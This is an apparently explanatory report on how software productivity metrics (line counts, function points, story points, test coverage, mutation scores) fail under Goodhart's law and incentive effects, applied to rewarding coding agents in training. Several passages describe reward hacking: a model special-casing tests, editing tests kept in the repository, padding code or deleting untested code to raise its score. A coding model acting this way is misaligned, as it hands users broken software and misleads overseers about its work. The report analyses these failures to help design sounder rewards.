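# Lessons from software productivity measurement for rewarding autonomous coding agents

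## What is measured when software work is rewarded, and why measures fail

Software productivity measurement is the practice of putting numbers on programmers' work. For about fifty years, companies have counted lines of code, defects, finished tasks and hours to plan projects, compare teams and set pay. Companies that build coding agents now use much the same kinds of measurement. A coding agent is a language model (an AI system that produces text, including code) that reads and edits files and runs commands in a software project to complete a task with little human help. Companies train and judge these agents by whether their code passes tests, reviewers approve it, a project accepts it and users keep it. In this report, a signal is any measurement of a piece of software work that someone uses to reward or judge it.

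### From an edit to a merged change

A program's source code is kept in a repository, a shared store that also records the history of changes to the code. Suppose an online shop's checkout code always rounds discounted prices up, so that an item at 9.99 with 15 per cent off costs 8.50 instead of 8.49. To fix this, a programmer copies the code, edits the function that computes the price and runs the project's tests. A test is a small program that calls a piece of the main program with a known input and compares the result with the right answer. A test for this bug would call the discount function with 9.99 and 15 and fail unless the function returned 8.49. Large projects have thousands of tests, and a server usually runs them whenever someone proposes a change.

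The proposal is a pull request, which shows the edited lines next to the old ones, with a note explaining the edit. Other programmers review it by reading it, asking questions, requesting changes and eventually approving it or giving up on it. A maintainer, someone with authority over the project's main code, then merges the pull request into that code or closes it. If merged, the change reaches users, who may be content, complain or quietly stop using the feature. Each step leaves a record that somebody can count.

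A coding agent goes through the same steps. It receives a written task and a copy of the repository. The model writes a command, such as a search for the word "discount". Ordinary software around the model runs the command and returns the output as text, which the model uses to write its next command. This loop continues through edits and test runs until the model marks the task as finished. One complete attempt during training is called a rollout, and the program, model or person that scores an attempt is called the grader.

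In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks many times, the grader gives each rollout a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the choices in high-scoring rollouts more probable and those in low-scoring ones less so. The reward does not indicate why a rollout scored well, so training strengthens whatever habits produced the score, whether the model wrote a correct discount function or code that returns 8.49 for the tested input and nonsense for every other. Earning a high score without completing the intended task is called reward hacking when a model does it, and usually gaming when people or organisations do.

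The same test suite can be used to train an agent or evaluate one, but its flaws have different effects in each case. Evaluation leaves the model unchanged, so a flaw in the tests only makes the score inaccurate. In training, the scores from many rollouts are used to update the model, so if a flaw in the tests leads to a behavior being rewarded, the model learns to repeat it. A suite that misjudges 2% of attempts may be accurate enough for evaluation and still be a poor reward, because training changes the kinds of attempts the model makes, and the 2% was estimated on the earlier kind. The two uses overlap somewhat. A company that trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one with the best evaluation score is also optimizing against the evaluation, though much less than training would.

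### Validity, reliability and the errors of graders

Validity is the degree to which a signal measures what people take it to measure. Ralph, Kuutila and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Teaching Software Metrology*. Programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub give stars to projects they like, so researchers who use stars to measure quality confuse it with popularity. In the shop, a test suite that only tries full-price purchases has low validity as a measure of whether discounts work.

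Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent measurements of the same work agree. For example, a test that contacts a payment server over the network may be flaky, meaning that it passes on one run and fails on another although the code hasn't changed.

The two failings need different fixes. Ralph and colleagues write an observed score as X = T + e_r + e_s, where T is the true quantity, e_r a random error and e_s a systematic one. They give the example of a coach timing sprinters from halfway down the track. He sometimes presses the button too early and sometimes too late, which is random error. His viewing angle also makes him start the watch a little late and stop it a little early every time, so his times are too short on average. Timing more races averages out the random error but not the systematic one. Likewise, running a flaky test twenty times gives a fair idea of whether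 the code works, but rerunning a suite that has no refund test can't show whether refunds work.

A proxy is a signal that stands in for something people want but do not measure directly. For example, the number of pull requests merged per week is a proxy for useful work. According to Third Bit's teaching notes, *Defining Productivity*, rewarding this number predictably leads to trivial pull requests and makes people less willing to take on complex work. Companies use it anyway, and *Pandemic Programming* (Ralph, Baltes and colleagues, 2020) names Microsoft as one large company that treated it as a proxy for productivity.

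Graders also make two kinds of plain mistakes. In a false positive, the grader accepts wrong work, such as the discount function that can return only one answer. In a false negative, it rejects correct work. For example, a test might require the error message "Invalid code" when the task never specified any wording, and so reject a correct repair that prints "Code not valid". Training on these mistakes teaches the model to repeat wrong work and avoid correct work.

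*Software Engineering Metrics* (Kaner and Bond, 2004) argues that every metric needs validation, even one that looks like a simple count. IEEE standard 1061 presumed that "direct" metrics were valid and gave mean time to failure as an example. But an average of two weeks between failures is appalling for someone who uses the program ten minutes a day, since that comes to one failure every 140 minutes of use, and tolerable for someone who runs it around the clock. The average can also hide differences in how people use the program. A secretary who knows a word processor well may rarely see it crash, while an occasional typist may see it crash often, and the mean describes neither person's experience.

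Cyclomatic complexity, introduced in 1976, counts the linearly independent paths through a piece of code, roughly the number of separate routes that its decisions create. *Making Software Metrics Useful* (Tempero and Ralph, 2026) accepts it as a count of paths. As a measure of complexity, however, it fails the representation condition, which requires the numbers to rank things as a direct comparison would, because it is easy to find two functions where the one with the higher count is plainly simpler. *Making Software Metrics Useful* compares this kind of metric to judging flower gardens by the number of rocks in them, but would keep the count as one indicator among several because it does correlate with complexity.

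All of this assumes agreement about what the signal should track, which is often missing. For *How Developers and Managers Define and Trade Productivity for Quality*, Storey, Houck and Zimmermann (2022) asked Microsoft staff in January 2020 to define productivity. Half of the developers defined it by activity, such as bugs fixed or pull requests issued, compared with 21 per cent of the managers. Two thirds of the managers mentioned performance or the quality of the outcome, compared with 35 per cent of the developers. Only 34 managers answered, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the gap is wide. A merged pull request could therefore be a valid signal of productivity by one group's definition and a weak one by the other's.

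### Goodhart's law and its four variants

A valid signal can stop being valid because someone adopts it. Charles Goodhart, writing in 1975 about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms covered by that slogan in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They picture a regulator who wants some goal G but cannot observe it, and so accepts only states of the world in which a metric M reaches some threshold.

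Regressional Goodhart requires only noise in the measure. If M equals G plus a random error, the cases with the highest M tend to have both high G and a lucky error, so selecting the top scorers selects partly for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. For example, if the true quality of a hundred patches is normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, a grader might add an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation. A patch that scores 80 then has an expected true quality of 65, because on average half of the 30 points above the mean are error. Every imperfect metric has this gap, but regressional Goodhart is the mildest of the four types because anyone who knows the size of the error can predict the gap and correct for it.

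Extremal Goodhart arises when selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges, which may read too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can bear. In code, shorter functions are often easier to read, but a programmer told to make every function as short as possible will write dense one-line expressions that are hard to follow. Data from ordinary functions would not have revealed the problem, because nobody had been writing functions like these. This matters a good deal for training, which produces code unlike the code on which people first checked the metric.

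Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a correlation but is wrong about what causes it. Careful programmers tend to write long explanations of their changes and also tend to introduce few bugs, but ordering everyone to write longer explanations may not reduce bugs. The same can happen with a reward model, which grades answers by predicting how people would rate them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how a reward model might learn that longer answers are better because informative answers happen to be long. Optimising against it then makes answers longer without improving them. In the crudest case, someone sets the metric directly, as when a teacher changes the grades.

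Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own aims. In the standard example, which may be apocryphal, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, which gave people a reason to breed them. Kaner consulted at a software company where managers watched the number of open bugs in a tracking system. Staff wrote new bugs on Post-It notes and stuck them to the inside wall of a cubicle until the official count was low enough to add a few more. Some notes fell off overnight and the janitor swept them up, but Kaner and Bond report that the system otherwise worked fairly well.

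Manheim and Garrabrant describe this kind of incentive as adding the regulator's metric to the agent's existing goal. Whether this causes problems depends on the original goal and the agent's abilities. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* excluded adversarial effects on the grounds that the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate their grader, and warned that its results might not extend to stronger models. Coding models have since become strong enough to edit the tests or special-case the expected answers.

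### Effort divided between measured and unmeasured work

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out how strong a reward should be when an employer can measure only some of an employee's duties, a question Goodhart's law does not settle. One of their main examples was a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the tests. The usual economic models, which included only one task, could not represent the opponents' worry.

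In the two-task version the worker chooses an amount of effort t₁ for the measured task and t₂ for the unmeasured one. The employer observes only x, which is t₁ plus some noise, and pays αx + β: a fixed sum β, and α for every measured unit. The worker keeps adding effort to the measured task until another unit of it costs as much as it pays. Knowing this, the employer looks for the best α. When the measurement is free of error the answer is

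α = B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂ / C₂₂

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of one more unit of effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₂₂ is how fast the burden of an extra unit of unmeasured work rises as the worker does more of that work, and C₁₂ is how fast it rises as the worker does more measured work. The formula subtracts the value of the unmeasured work that the reward drives out from the value of the measured work. If the tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive and the reward should be weaker, possibly even negative. If doing one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the reward should be stronger. The reward should also be weaker when the measurement is noisy and the worker dislikes risk.

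Their starkest result concerns a job that is worthless if the unmeasured part gets no attention, done by a worker who cares only about total effort, not how it is divided between tasks. The best contract is then a flat wage with no incentive pay. If α is positive, the worker spends every hour on the task that pays, and the job is worth nothing. If α is zero, the worker has no reason to prefer either task and is willing to divide the time as the employer asks. The proof relies on Holmstrom and Milgrom's explicit assumption that people will do a certain amount of work without being paid by the unit, because up to a point they do not mind working.

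Suppose a programmer has ten hours to divide between behaviour that the tests check and maintainability, meaning how easily other people can understand and change the code later. Suppose also that the value of the result is the hours she spends on one multiplied by the hours she spends on the other. An even split gives 5 × 5 = 25, and a split of eight and two gives 16. If her bonus depends only on tests, she spends all ten hours on the tested behaviour, and the value is 10 × 0 = 0. If the bonus also persuades her to work four more hours, the value is still 14 × 0 = 0.

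The harm in that example comes mostly from multiplying the two kinds of hours. If value were their sum, every split of ten hours would be worth 10, a bonus on tests would do no harm, and the four extra hours would be pure gain. So people who disagree about rewarding tests may really disagree about how much unmaintainable code is worth once it passes them. The sum is closer to the truth for a script that someone will run once and delete, while the product is closer for a bank's ledger, which other programmers will alter for decades.

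A coding agent does not get tired or resent overtime, but rewarding it for test results still strengthens the habits that help with tests and not the others. An employer can avoid this problem by paying a flat wage and still get a day's work. The same remedy fails for an agent, because if every rollout earns the same reward, reinforcement learning has no signal to favor one over another and the model does not improve. Anyone training an agent therefore has to choose something to measure.

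### Austin's theory of measurement dysfunction

Austin (1996), in *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations*, applied this kind of economics to office work, and to software in particular. He classifies measurement by its purpose. Motivational measurement is meant to change how the people being measured behave, through bonuses, promotion or the threat of dismissal. Informational measurement is meant only to provide information, such as where a process wastes time or whether a project needs more staff next month. It should not affect behavior, since the figures are most accurate when people act as they would if they weren't being measured.

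Whether a figure is informational or motivational depends on how the manager uses it. A report that a project is three weeks late is informational if the manager responds by sending help, and motivational if the manager consults it when deciding on raises. A manager can promise to use the report only for information, but Austin thinks that staff will not believe this unless trust is greater than it usually is in organisations, and that they will start manipulating the numbers as a precaution. Managers like to compare their charts to the instruments in a cockpit. In Austin's version of the comparison, gremlins operate the flaps and the fuel line, and they also control what the dials show because they fear that the pilot will replace them. In the chapter *Purely Informational Measurement*, E. G. Tilford, one of eight software measurement experts whom Austin interviewed, wishes for a way to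 separate measurement from motivation but says he does not know one.

Part of this problem goes away with a coding model, because the company can check whether a score enters a training run, and no promise to the model is involved. But rewards from earlier training have lasting effects. A model that learned to special-case tests when passing them was rewarded brings that habit into an evaluation that gives no reward.

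Austin also argues that when only part of the work is measured and rewarded, workers shift their effort towards that part. Code Arcana's *A review of Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* (2018) summarises his model. A worker divides time between two tasks for a customer who would like a certain mix, such as 40 per cent of one and 60 per cent of the other. A worker who knows this and wants to do a good job will choose about that mix unprompted. Once the boss pays for one of the tasks, the worker moves away from that mix towards the paid task. The programmers' blog Joel on Software (2002) makes a similar point, that without complete supervision, people have an incentive to "work to the measurement".

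Kaner and Bond take two terms from Austin, distortion and dysfunction. A measurement system causes distortion when it gives people a reason to spend time improving the numbers instead of doing what the organisation wants. It is dysfunctional when the distortion makes them deliver less value than they would with no measurement. In the invented example, a programmer without a bonus might work eight hours, four on each side, for a value of 16. With the bonus she works ten hours, all on the tested side, for a value of 0. Her manager's wall chart shows only the tested side, which has gone from 4 to 10, so the manager has every reason to think the scheme is working.

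How far to believe Austin's argument depends mostly on what programmers would do without a bonus. If they would have done nothing useful, a partial measure cannot make matters worse. His argument assumes workers who care about the result and know what the customer wants. He supports it with a formal model, a wide reading of earlier studies and eight interviews, but no experiment. In the chapter *Interviews with Software Measurement Experts*, he concludes from the model that software development is usually poorly suited to control by measurement. Code Arcana fairly objects that the book has no convincing proposal for getting more work out of people by other means.

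### When a measure holds up

Holmstrom and Milgrom offer an explanation of when rewarding a measure works. Contracts for commercial buildings commonly include incentives for finishing on time, while contracts for remodelling a house rarely do, even though delays also trouble homeowners and lateness is equally easy to measure in both. They argue that commercial work is more standardised, so the buyer can specify and check quality, and a builder cannot save time through bad workmanship without being noticed. Factories that pay by the piece often inspect the pieces carefully to prevent the same problem. Another arrangement is to separate the jobs, so that one worker does the easily measured tasks with strong incentives and another does the rest on flatter pay.

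Austin also allows an exception for measures so complete that they leave no room for subversion, though he considers it a special case. But a measure need not be perfect to be useful, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, give a mathematical account of which imperfections matter. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which pushing the measure too far does nothing for the goal, from a strong one, under which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, that is, on how often very large discrepancies occur, and that long tails favour harm. A measure with a small average error can therefore still do harm if it is badly wrong in a few cases, because searching for the highest score tends to find those cases.

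The shop has both kinds of measure. There are 100,000 prices from 0.01 to 1,000.00 and 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100, so a computer can compare the discount function with a trusted calculation in all of the roughly ten million cases. A function that passes gives the right price every time, however the agent arrived at it, and the test misses only minor qualities such as speed and tidiness. The checkout as a whole can't be tested this way because the variety of baskets, cards and interruptions is endless. A few hundred tests cover only a sample, and a program may pass them all and still charge the wrong customer. For this long tail, the reward needs a guard, such as a reviewer or a set of held-out tests, which the agent cannot see while it works. The agent must also be unable to change the guard. Coding agents edit files, so an agent could change any tests stored in the repository with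 the rest of the code.

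## Counting output: lines of code, function points and tokens

For decades, managers relied on counting lines of source code, which was cheaper than paying for tests and reviewers because a computer could do it in seconds. They divided the count by time to rate programmers and projects in lines per person per month, and divided errors by the count to rate quality. They also used the count to price work. *Understanding Software Productivity*, an examination of large software projects, assumes that 10,000 lines may cost a company $100,000 to $250,000, or $10 to $25 a line.

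The number of lines of code does track effort. *An Empirical Study of Function Points Analysis Reliability* (Connolley, 1990) describes a comparison of 24 IBM applications in which lines of code and hours of development work had a correlation of at least 0.86. However, people disagree about what to count. Some counts include comments or data definitions and others leave them out (Gray, 1999, *Applicability of Metrology to Information Technology*), and Connolley mentions a list of eleven variations. A company can fix that by using one definition consistently, but a line in one language still won't be equivalent to a line in another.

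### Why a terser language looks less productive

Capers Jones, a specialist in software measurement, observed that productivity measured in lines of code "paradoxically went backwards as real productivity improved". *Cross-language productivity comparisons* (Sommerville, 2008) gives the example of a control system that a programmer could write in assembly, which spells out individual machine instructions, or in C, where one line can replace several such instructions. The last two rows below add an assumed cost of $2,000 a week.

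| | Assembly | C |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 5,000 | 1,500 |
| Development time | 28 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Lines per four-week month | 714 | 300 |
| Total cost | $56,000 | $40,000 |
| Cost per line | $11.20 | $26.67 |

The C version does the same job, is finished eight weeks sooner and costs 29 per cent less, but its programmer is less than half as productive when measured by lines of code.

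Jones's explanation, which Gray quotes, is that much of the cost of software is fixed. Working out what the system should do takes the same effort in any language, so a shorter program spreads that effort over fewer lines. In Sommerville's example, ten weeks of work are identical in both versions. But fixed costs explain only part of the gap. Excluding those ten weeks, the assembly programmer still produces 278 lines a week and the C programmer 150, because each line of C does more and takes longer to get right.

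Comparing only programs in the same language avoids this problem, but counting lines still penalizes programmers who improve a program by shortening it. MacTrast's *Amazing Apple Anecdote* (2012) gives an example from the recollections of the programmer Andy Hertzfeld. In early 1982, managers of the team writing software for Apple's Lisa computer wanted to ship within six months. They made every engineer submit a form each Friday with the number of lines written that week. Bill Atkinson, who wrote the Lisa's graphics library, had just replaced the routines that calculate regions of the screen. According to a copy of the story that evanfarrar (2010) posted on GitHub, the new code was six times faster and 2,000 lines shorter, so Atkinson entered -2000. The managers stopped asking him for the form a few weeks later.

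This is an anecdote, and the details vary between tellings. Third Bit's version describes a timesheet and a daily count. The anecdote doesn't show how often good work shortens a program, but one such case is enough to show that a line count can give good work a negative score.

### Function points

In 1979, Allan Albrecht of IBM presented function points as an alternative to lines of code. They measure a program's size by what it provides to its users, regardless of programming language. A later draft guideline, Albrecht (1983), in *Measuring Application Development and Maintenance*, distinguishes the output, or work-product, from the work-effort that goes into it. Jones adds in *Read About the Universal Software Metric* that lines of code cannot measure work that involves no coding, such as design and user documentation.

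The counter first lists the program's components, which are of five kinds: internal files, external files, inputs, outputs and inquiries. A "file" here is a logically related group of data, however the computer stores it. The program maintains internal files but only reads external files from other systems. Inputs change the data, outputs produce something such as a report, and inquiries let a user look something up. The counter rates each component as low, average or high in complexity, according to how many pieces of data it involves, and looks up its value, from 3 to 15, in a standard table.

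Suppose the online shop adds a feature for managing discount codes:

| Component | Kind | Complexity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored discount codes | Internal file | Low | 7 |
| Product list from the stock system | External file | Low | 5 |
| Add a code | Input | Low | 3 |
| Delete a code | Input | Low | 3 |
| Monthly report on discounts | Output | Average | 5 |
| Look up a code | Inquiry | Low | 3 |
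| Total | | | 26 |

The last step adjusts the total for 14 general characteristics, such as how fast the system must run and whether it has to work at several sites. The counter scores each from 0 to 5, multiplies the sum by 0.01 and adds 0.65 to get a multiplier. If the scores sum to 30, the multiplier is 0.95 and the feature comes to 24.7 function points.

This removes Jones's paradox. If Sommerville's control system had 30 function points in either language, the assembly programmer would deliver 4.3 a month and the C programmer 6. (The number 30 is invented, and Connolley describes the method as suited to business information systems more than real-time ones, but the ranking would be the same for any total.)

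Counting function points requires judgement. A second counter who rated the stored codes as average and the report as high would reach 31 points before adjustment, 19 per cent more for the same feature. As Connolley describes it, Low and Jeffery's experiment in *Function points in the estimation and evaluation of the software process* (1990) had 22 experienced counters size two small programs from written specifications. The standard deviation of their counts was 45.5 per cent of the mean for one program and 33.8 per cent for the other. Excluding the counters from one organisation reduced the larger figure to 21.6 per cent. Low and Jeffery still concluded that function points were a more consistent early measure of size than lines of code, which nobody can count until the program exists.

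Connolley got better agreement by giving people the same manual and real applications from their own companies. Twenty-five sites took part, and the applications averaged 582 function points. Across 29 pairs of independent counts using the standard method, the correlation was 0.93 and each count lay on average 10.5 per cent from the midpoint of its pair. With a newer method that the counters knew less well, the average distance was 17.3 per cent. Connolley puts Low and Jeffery's spread at 23 to 31 per cent on the same scale. That is a little high if counts are normally distributed, because the average distance from the midpoint of a pair is then 0.56 standard deviations. On that basis their spread is 19 to 26 per cent, still about twice the 10.5 per cent Connolley found with the standard method.

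If each count is 10.5 per cent from the midpoint, the two counts are 21 per cent apart. A manager who gives one project to each counter therefore can't detect a 10 per cent improvement in productivity, though averaging over many projects might reveal it. Chris Kemerer, who supervised Connolley's thesis, published a field experiment on the same two methods in 1993 and also found that counters reached similar results. Kemerer and Porter (1992), in *Improving the reliability of function point measurement*, traced most of the potential for disagreement to a small number of factors, so clearer rules for a few contested cases should help. However, Connolley's counters were volunteers, so their agreement is weak evidence of how a team would count its own work if a bonus depended on the total.

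The evidence that function points predict effort better than lines of code is also mixed. Connolley reports a 1987 test in which Kemerer applied several estimating models to 15 projects. SLIM, a model that takes lines of code as its input, missed the actual effort by an average of 772 per cent, compared with 103 per cent for function points. But after the predictions were rescaled by regression, SLIM accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in effort and function points for 55 per cent. SLIM's errors were largely systematic, so a company could have corrected them using its own past projects.

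### Story points, commits and pull requests

Many teams now plan with story points, which take less work to estimate than function points but are far more subjective. The team compares each task with earlier ones and assigns it a number. A simple change might get 2 points, and one that looks about twice as hard might get 4. The team uses the total it finishes in a week or two to help decide how much to take on next.

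Story points have no meaning outside the team, and the people who do the work also estimate its size. If a manager asks for 40 points a week instead of 30, the team can meet the target by scoring every 3-point task as a 4. Third Bit lists inflated estimates as the expected result of rewarding story points but offers no measurements, so the evidence is anecdotal. The anecdotes are plausible because the team has a clear incentive to inflate its estimates. A researcher could test for inflation by mixing old tasks, without their original scores, into a team's current estimating sessions and checking whether the scores had risen.

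Counts of commits and pull requests come from a project's records rather than the team's estimates. A commit is a set of edits that a programmer saves to the project's history. In 2023 the consulting firm McKinsey proposed measuring individual developers partly by counts of commits, pull requests and code reviews. Third Bit's *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* objects that developers who know about the count will make more and smaller commits, and that counting tickets, the written requests for work, leads people to split them. It gives no figures for how much this happens, but a programmer who renames a function used in 40 files can save the work as one commit or as 40.

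### Size as a confounder

Metrics meant to measure something else can turn out to measure size. Object-oriented programs consist of classes, which bundle data with the functions that work on it. By the late 1990s, researchers had proposed many metrics for classes, such as coupling, the number of other classes that a class uses or is used by. Several studies had found more faults in classes with high scores, so the metrics seemed ready for use as warnings of bad design.

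El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel (1999), in *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics*, suspected that these studies had mostly rediscovered that big classes have more faults. A confounder is a third factor that influences two others and so makes them appear related. A large class has more room for faults, and it also tends to use more of the other classes. They illustrated the effect with 220 imaginary classes:

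| | Faulty | Not faulty | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All classes, high coupling | 91 | 19 | 83% |
| All classes, low coupling | 19 | 91 | 17% |
| Large classes, high coupling | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| Large classes, low coupling | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| Small classes, high coupling | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Small classes, low coupling | 9 | 90 | 9% |

Among classes of similar size, coupling makes no difference to the odds of a fault, and the odds ratio is 1. But coupling looks very harmful in the top two rows, where the odds are 91 to 19 with high coupling and 19 to 91 with low coupling, a ratio of 22.9.

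They then examined 174 classes from a telecommunications system, 70 of which had contained faults that caused failures for users. Of the seven metrics with enough data to analyse, two showed no link with faults. The other five showed a link, but it disappeared in every case when the analysis included lines of code. For example, a rise of one standard deviation in a class's number of functions, weighted by their complexity, multiplied the odds of a fault by 1.74. With size held constant, the multiplier was 0.80, which was statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Size still had an effect, with a multiplier of 2.37.

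One system is not enough evidence, especially since that metric had a correlation of 0.88 with lines of code, which makes the two hard to separate. The study appeared in a journal as El Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues (2001). Tahir and Xiao (2021) report that both this study and a later analysis by Zhou and colleagues (2014) found a significant effect of class size on the validity of most of these metrics.

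*Comments on "The confounding effect of class size on the validity of object-oriented metrics"* (Evanco, 2003) disputes calling class size a confounder. A confounder has to come before the thing it distorts, but designers can often measure coupling before anyone writes code. A tangled design may lead to long classes, which then contain faults. In that case, holding size constant would hide a real effect of the design. This matters more for deciding whether to simplify a design than for grading finished code, because in El Emam's data the metrics added little information beyond a line count.

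The same suspicion applies to any count that grows with the amount of code. A programmer who wrote twice as much last month will probably have more commits, more tests and more bugs. Dividing the count by the size of the code corrects for this fairly well as long as nobody has a reason to change the size. A program with ten bugs in 1,000 lines has a rate of 10 per thousand. If the programmer pads it to 2,000 lines without fixing any bugs or adding new ones, the rate falls to 5.

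### Code written by models, and tokens

AI has brought line counts back into use. Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. It also reported that daily code contributions per engineer in the third quarter were over 45 times the 2024 level.

The 90 per cent figure is Claude's share of the text, which alone doesn't show whether Claude replaced human work or added to it. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day. Claude's share is 90 per cent if she now writes 10 and Claude writes 90, but also if she still writes 100 and Claude adds 900. The 45-fold rise rules out simple replacement. If the 2024 level was 100 lines, the total is now 4,500, of which people may write up to about 450. Engineers could therefore be typing less than before or more, although the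 filing says that they increasingly direct and review instead of writing line by line.

A 45-fold rise in code is an enormous change in how the company works, but it doesn't show a 45-fold rise in useful software. Third Bit cites a 2017 field study of 20 developers who spent about a quarter of their working day coding. If a model did all of the coding and nothing else, a developer could spend the whole day on the other three quarters of the job and finish at most a third more work. Claude also helps with design, debugging and review, so the real gain may be far larger, but we can't tell from the line count where it falls between 1.3-fold and 45-fold.

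Extra code also makes work for other people. Third Bit cites research by Xu and colleagues (2025) in which AI tools raised the output of less experienced contributors, while senior developers had 6.5 per cent more code to review and their own productivity fell by 19 per cent. It also cites a study by He and colleagues (2026) of 807 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor. The large initial gain in development speed faded, but the increases in code complexity and in warnings from automatic checkers persisted. A company that counted output during the first month would have recorded the faster development and missed most of the harm.

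In 2026, some companies reportedly ranked staff by how many tokens they used. Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, and providers charge by them. In Albrecht's terms, a token count measures effort, but these companies ranked staff as if it measured the product. Under such a ranking, someone who solves a problem with one clear request will rank below someone who runs five agents on the same problem and discards four of the results, and someone who leaves an agent rereading the repository overnight would rank even higher.

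Token use could still correlate with good work, because keen and capable programmers may experiment most. Third Bit mentions a two-year study at a large IT organisation in which developers who used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, were consistently more active than non-users even before the company introduced it. Ranking programmers by token use might therefore identify some strong ones, but ordering the others to use more tokens would not make them better programmers. A token count is the right number for budgeting, since it determines the bill.

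### Counts as a training reward

A programmer paid by the line is weakly limited by having to type the lines and by colleagues who will notice if they are absurd. A model in training has neither limit. It can write as much in each rollout as the company allows, and if the reward is based on the amount of output, reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior produced the most.

A model rewarded for lines of code as well as correctness could write the shop's discount function with a separate line for each of the roughly ten million combinations of price and percentage. The function would pass the exhaustive test, though three lines would be enough. This is a clear case of extremal Goodhart, since no person would write such a program.

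The other counts fail in much the same way. Rewarding function points encourages an agent to add reports and screens that nobody requested. An agent rewarded for story points can raise its estimates if it sizes its own tasks, and one rewarded for commits can commit after every edit. A separate grader could prevent the agent from inflating a task's size by setting it in advance. But the agent would then earn the points by finishing the task, and checking whether it had finished would require something other than the count.

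Penalizing length instead of rewarding it doesn't help much. A small penalty can discourage padding if the rest of the reward reliably detects broken code, and a company has good reason to penalize an agent for the tokens it uses. But Atkinson's -2000 lines were an improvement only because the new routines still worked and ran six times faster. If no test covers refunds, a model rewarded for shorter code can get the same -2000 by deleting the refund code.

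## Test coverage and mutation score as measures of testing

A model can delete the refund code undetected only if no test runs it, so a team that relies on tests also needs to know how good they are. The ideal measure would be the share of the program's faults that the tests detect, but nobody knows how many faults a program has, so teams use two proxies. Coverage measures how much of the program the tests run, and the mutation score measures what share of deliberately planted faults they detect.

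### Statement and branch coverage

Statement coverage is the fraction of a program's executable statements that the tests run. Branch coverage, or decision coverage, is the fraction of the branches they take, where an `if` has one branch for true and one for false. Here is a five-line version of the shop's discount function, with a test:

```
def discounted(price, percent):
    if percent > 100:
        percent = 100
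    cut = price * percent / 100
    return round(price - cut, 2)

def test_discounted():
    discounted(9.99, 120)
    discounted(9.99, 15)
```

The call with 120 runs every statement, so it reaches 100 per cent statement coverage by itself. It never skips the third line, so full branch coverage needs the call with 15 as well. With both calls the test reaches 100 per cent on both measures, but it doesn't check the prices the function returns, so it can fail only if the function crashes. If someone changed the minus sign in the function's last line to a plus, the shop would charge 11.49 instead of 8.49 and the test would still pass.

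### Mutation testing

Mutation testing exposes this weakness. A tool first checks that all the tests pass on the original program. It then makes a copy with one small change, such as the plus sign above, and runs the tests on this copy, called a mutant. If any test fails, the mutant has been "killed"; otherwise it has "survived". The tool repeats this with other changes, and the mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

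The table shows three mutants of the discount function and what happens to them as the test improves.

| Mutant | Test checks nothing | Test requires 8.49 for 15% | Test also requires 0 for 120% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus becomes plus | Survives | Killed | Killed |
| Tool removes `percent = 100` | Survives | Survives | Killed |
| `>` becomes `>=` | Survives | Survives | Survives |

Coverage is 100 per cent in all three columns. With the second mutant, a customer would receive 2.00 for taking the item, and the mutant's survival shows the programmer which check is missing. The third is an equivalent mutant, which no test can kill, because a percentage of exactly 100 stays 100 and the price doesn't change. Software can't identify all equivalent mutants, so a mutation score of 100 per cent is often impossible and nobody knows exactly what the maximum is.

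Planted faults, or mutants, are useful only if the tests that detect them also detect real faults. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) examined 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. It compared test suites that missed each fault with the same suites after a developer had added or strengthened a test to expose it. For 73 per cent of the faults, the improved suite also detected mutants that the old one had missed. Across 480 pairs of suites, the mutation score rose in 75 per cent and statement coverage in only 46 per cent.

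A further 10 per cent of the faults would have needed stronger or new kinds of mutant. The remaining 17 per cent had no counterpart among mutants, mostly because the programmer had used the wrong algorithm. Mutation also alters only existing code, so if nobody has written the refund code, no surviving mutant will reveal that it is missing.

### Does higher coverage mean better tests?

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, used the developers' own tests for five Java programs, the largest with 724,000 lines. From each program's tests they drew 1,000 random suites of each size (3 tests, 10, 30 and so on), 31,000 suites in all, and measured each suite's coverage and how many mutants it killed. When they ignored suite size, the rank correlation between coverage and mutants killed was at least 0.79 in every program. A correlation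 of 0.8 on the scale they used means that the suite with higher coverage also killed more mutants in nine out of ten pairs.

But larger suites tend to cover more code and kill more mutants, so size could be a confounder, as El Emam and colleagues found for classes. Among suites of equal size, the correlation between coverage and mutation score was lower in every program and typically low to moderate. For Joda Time, a date library, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85.

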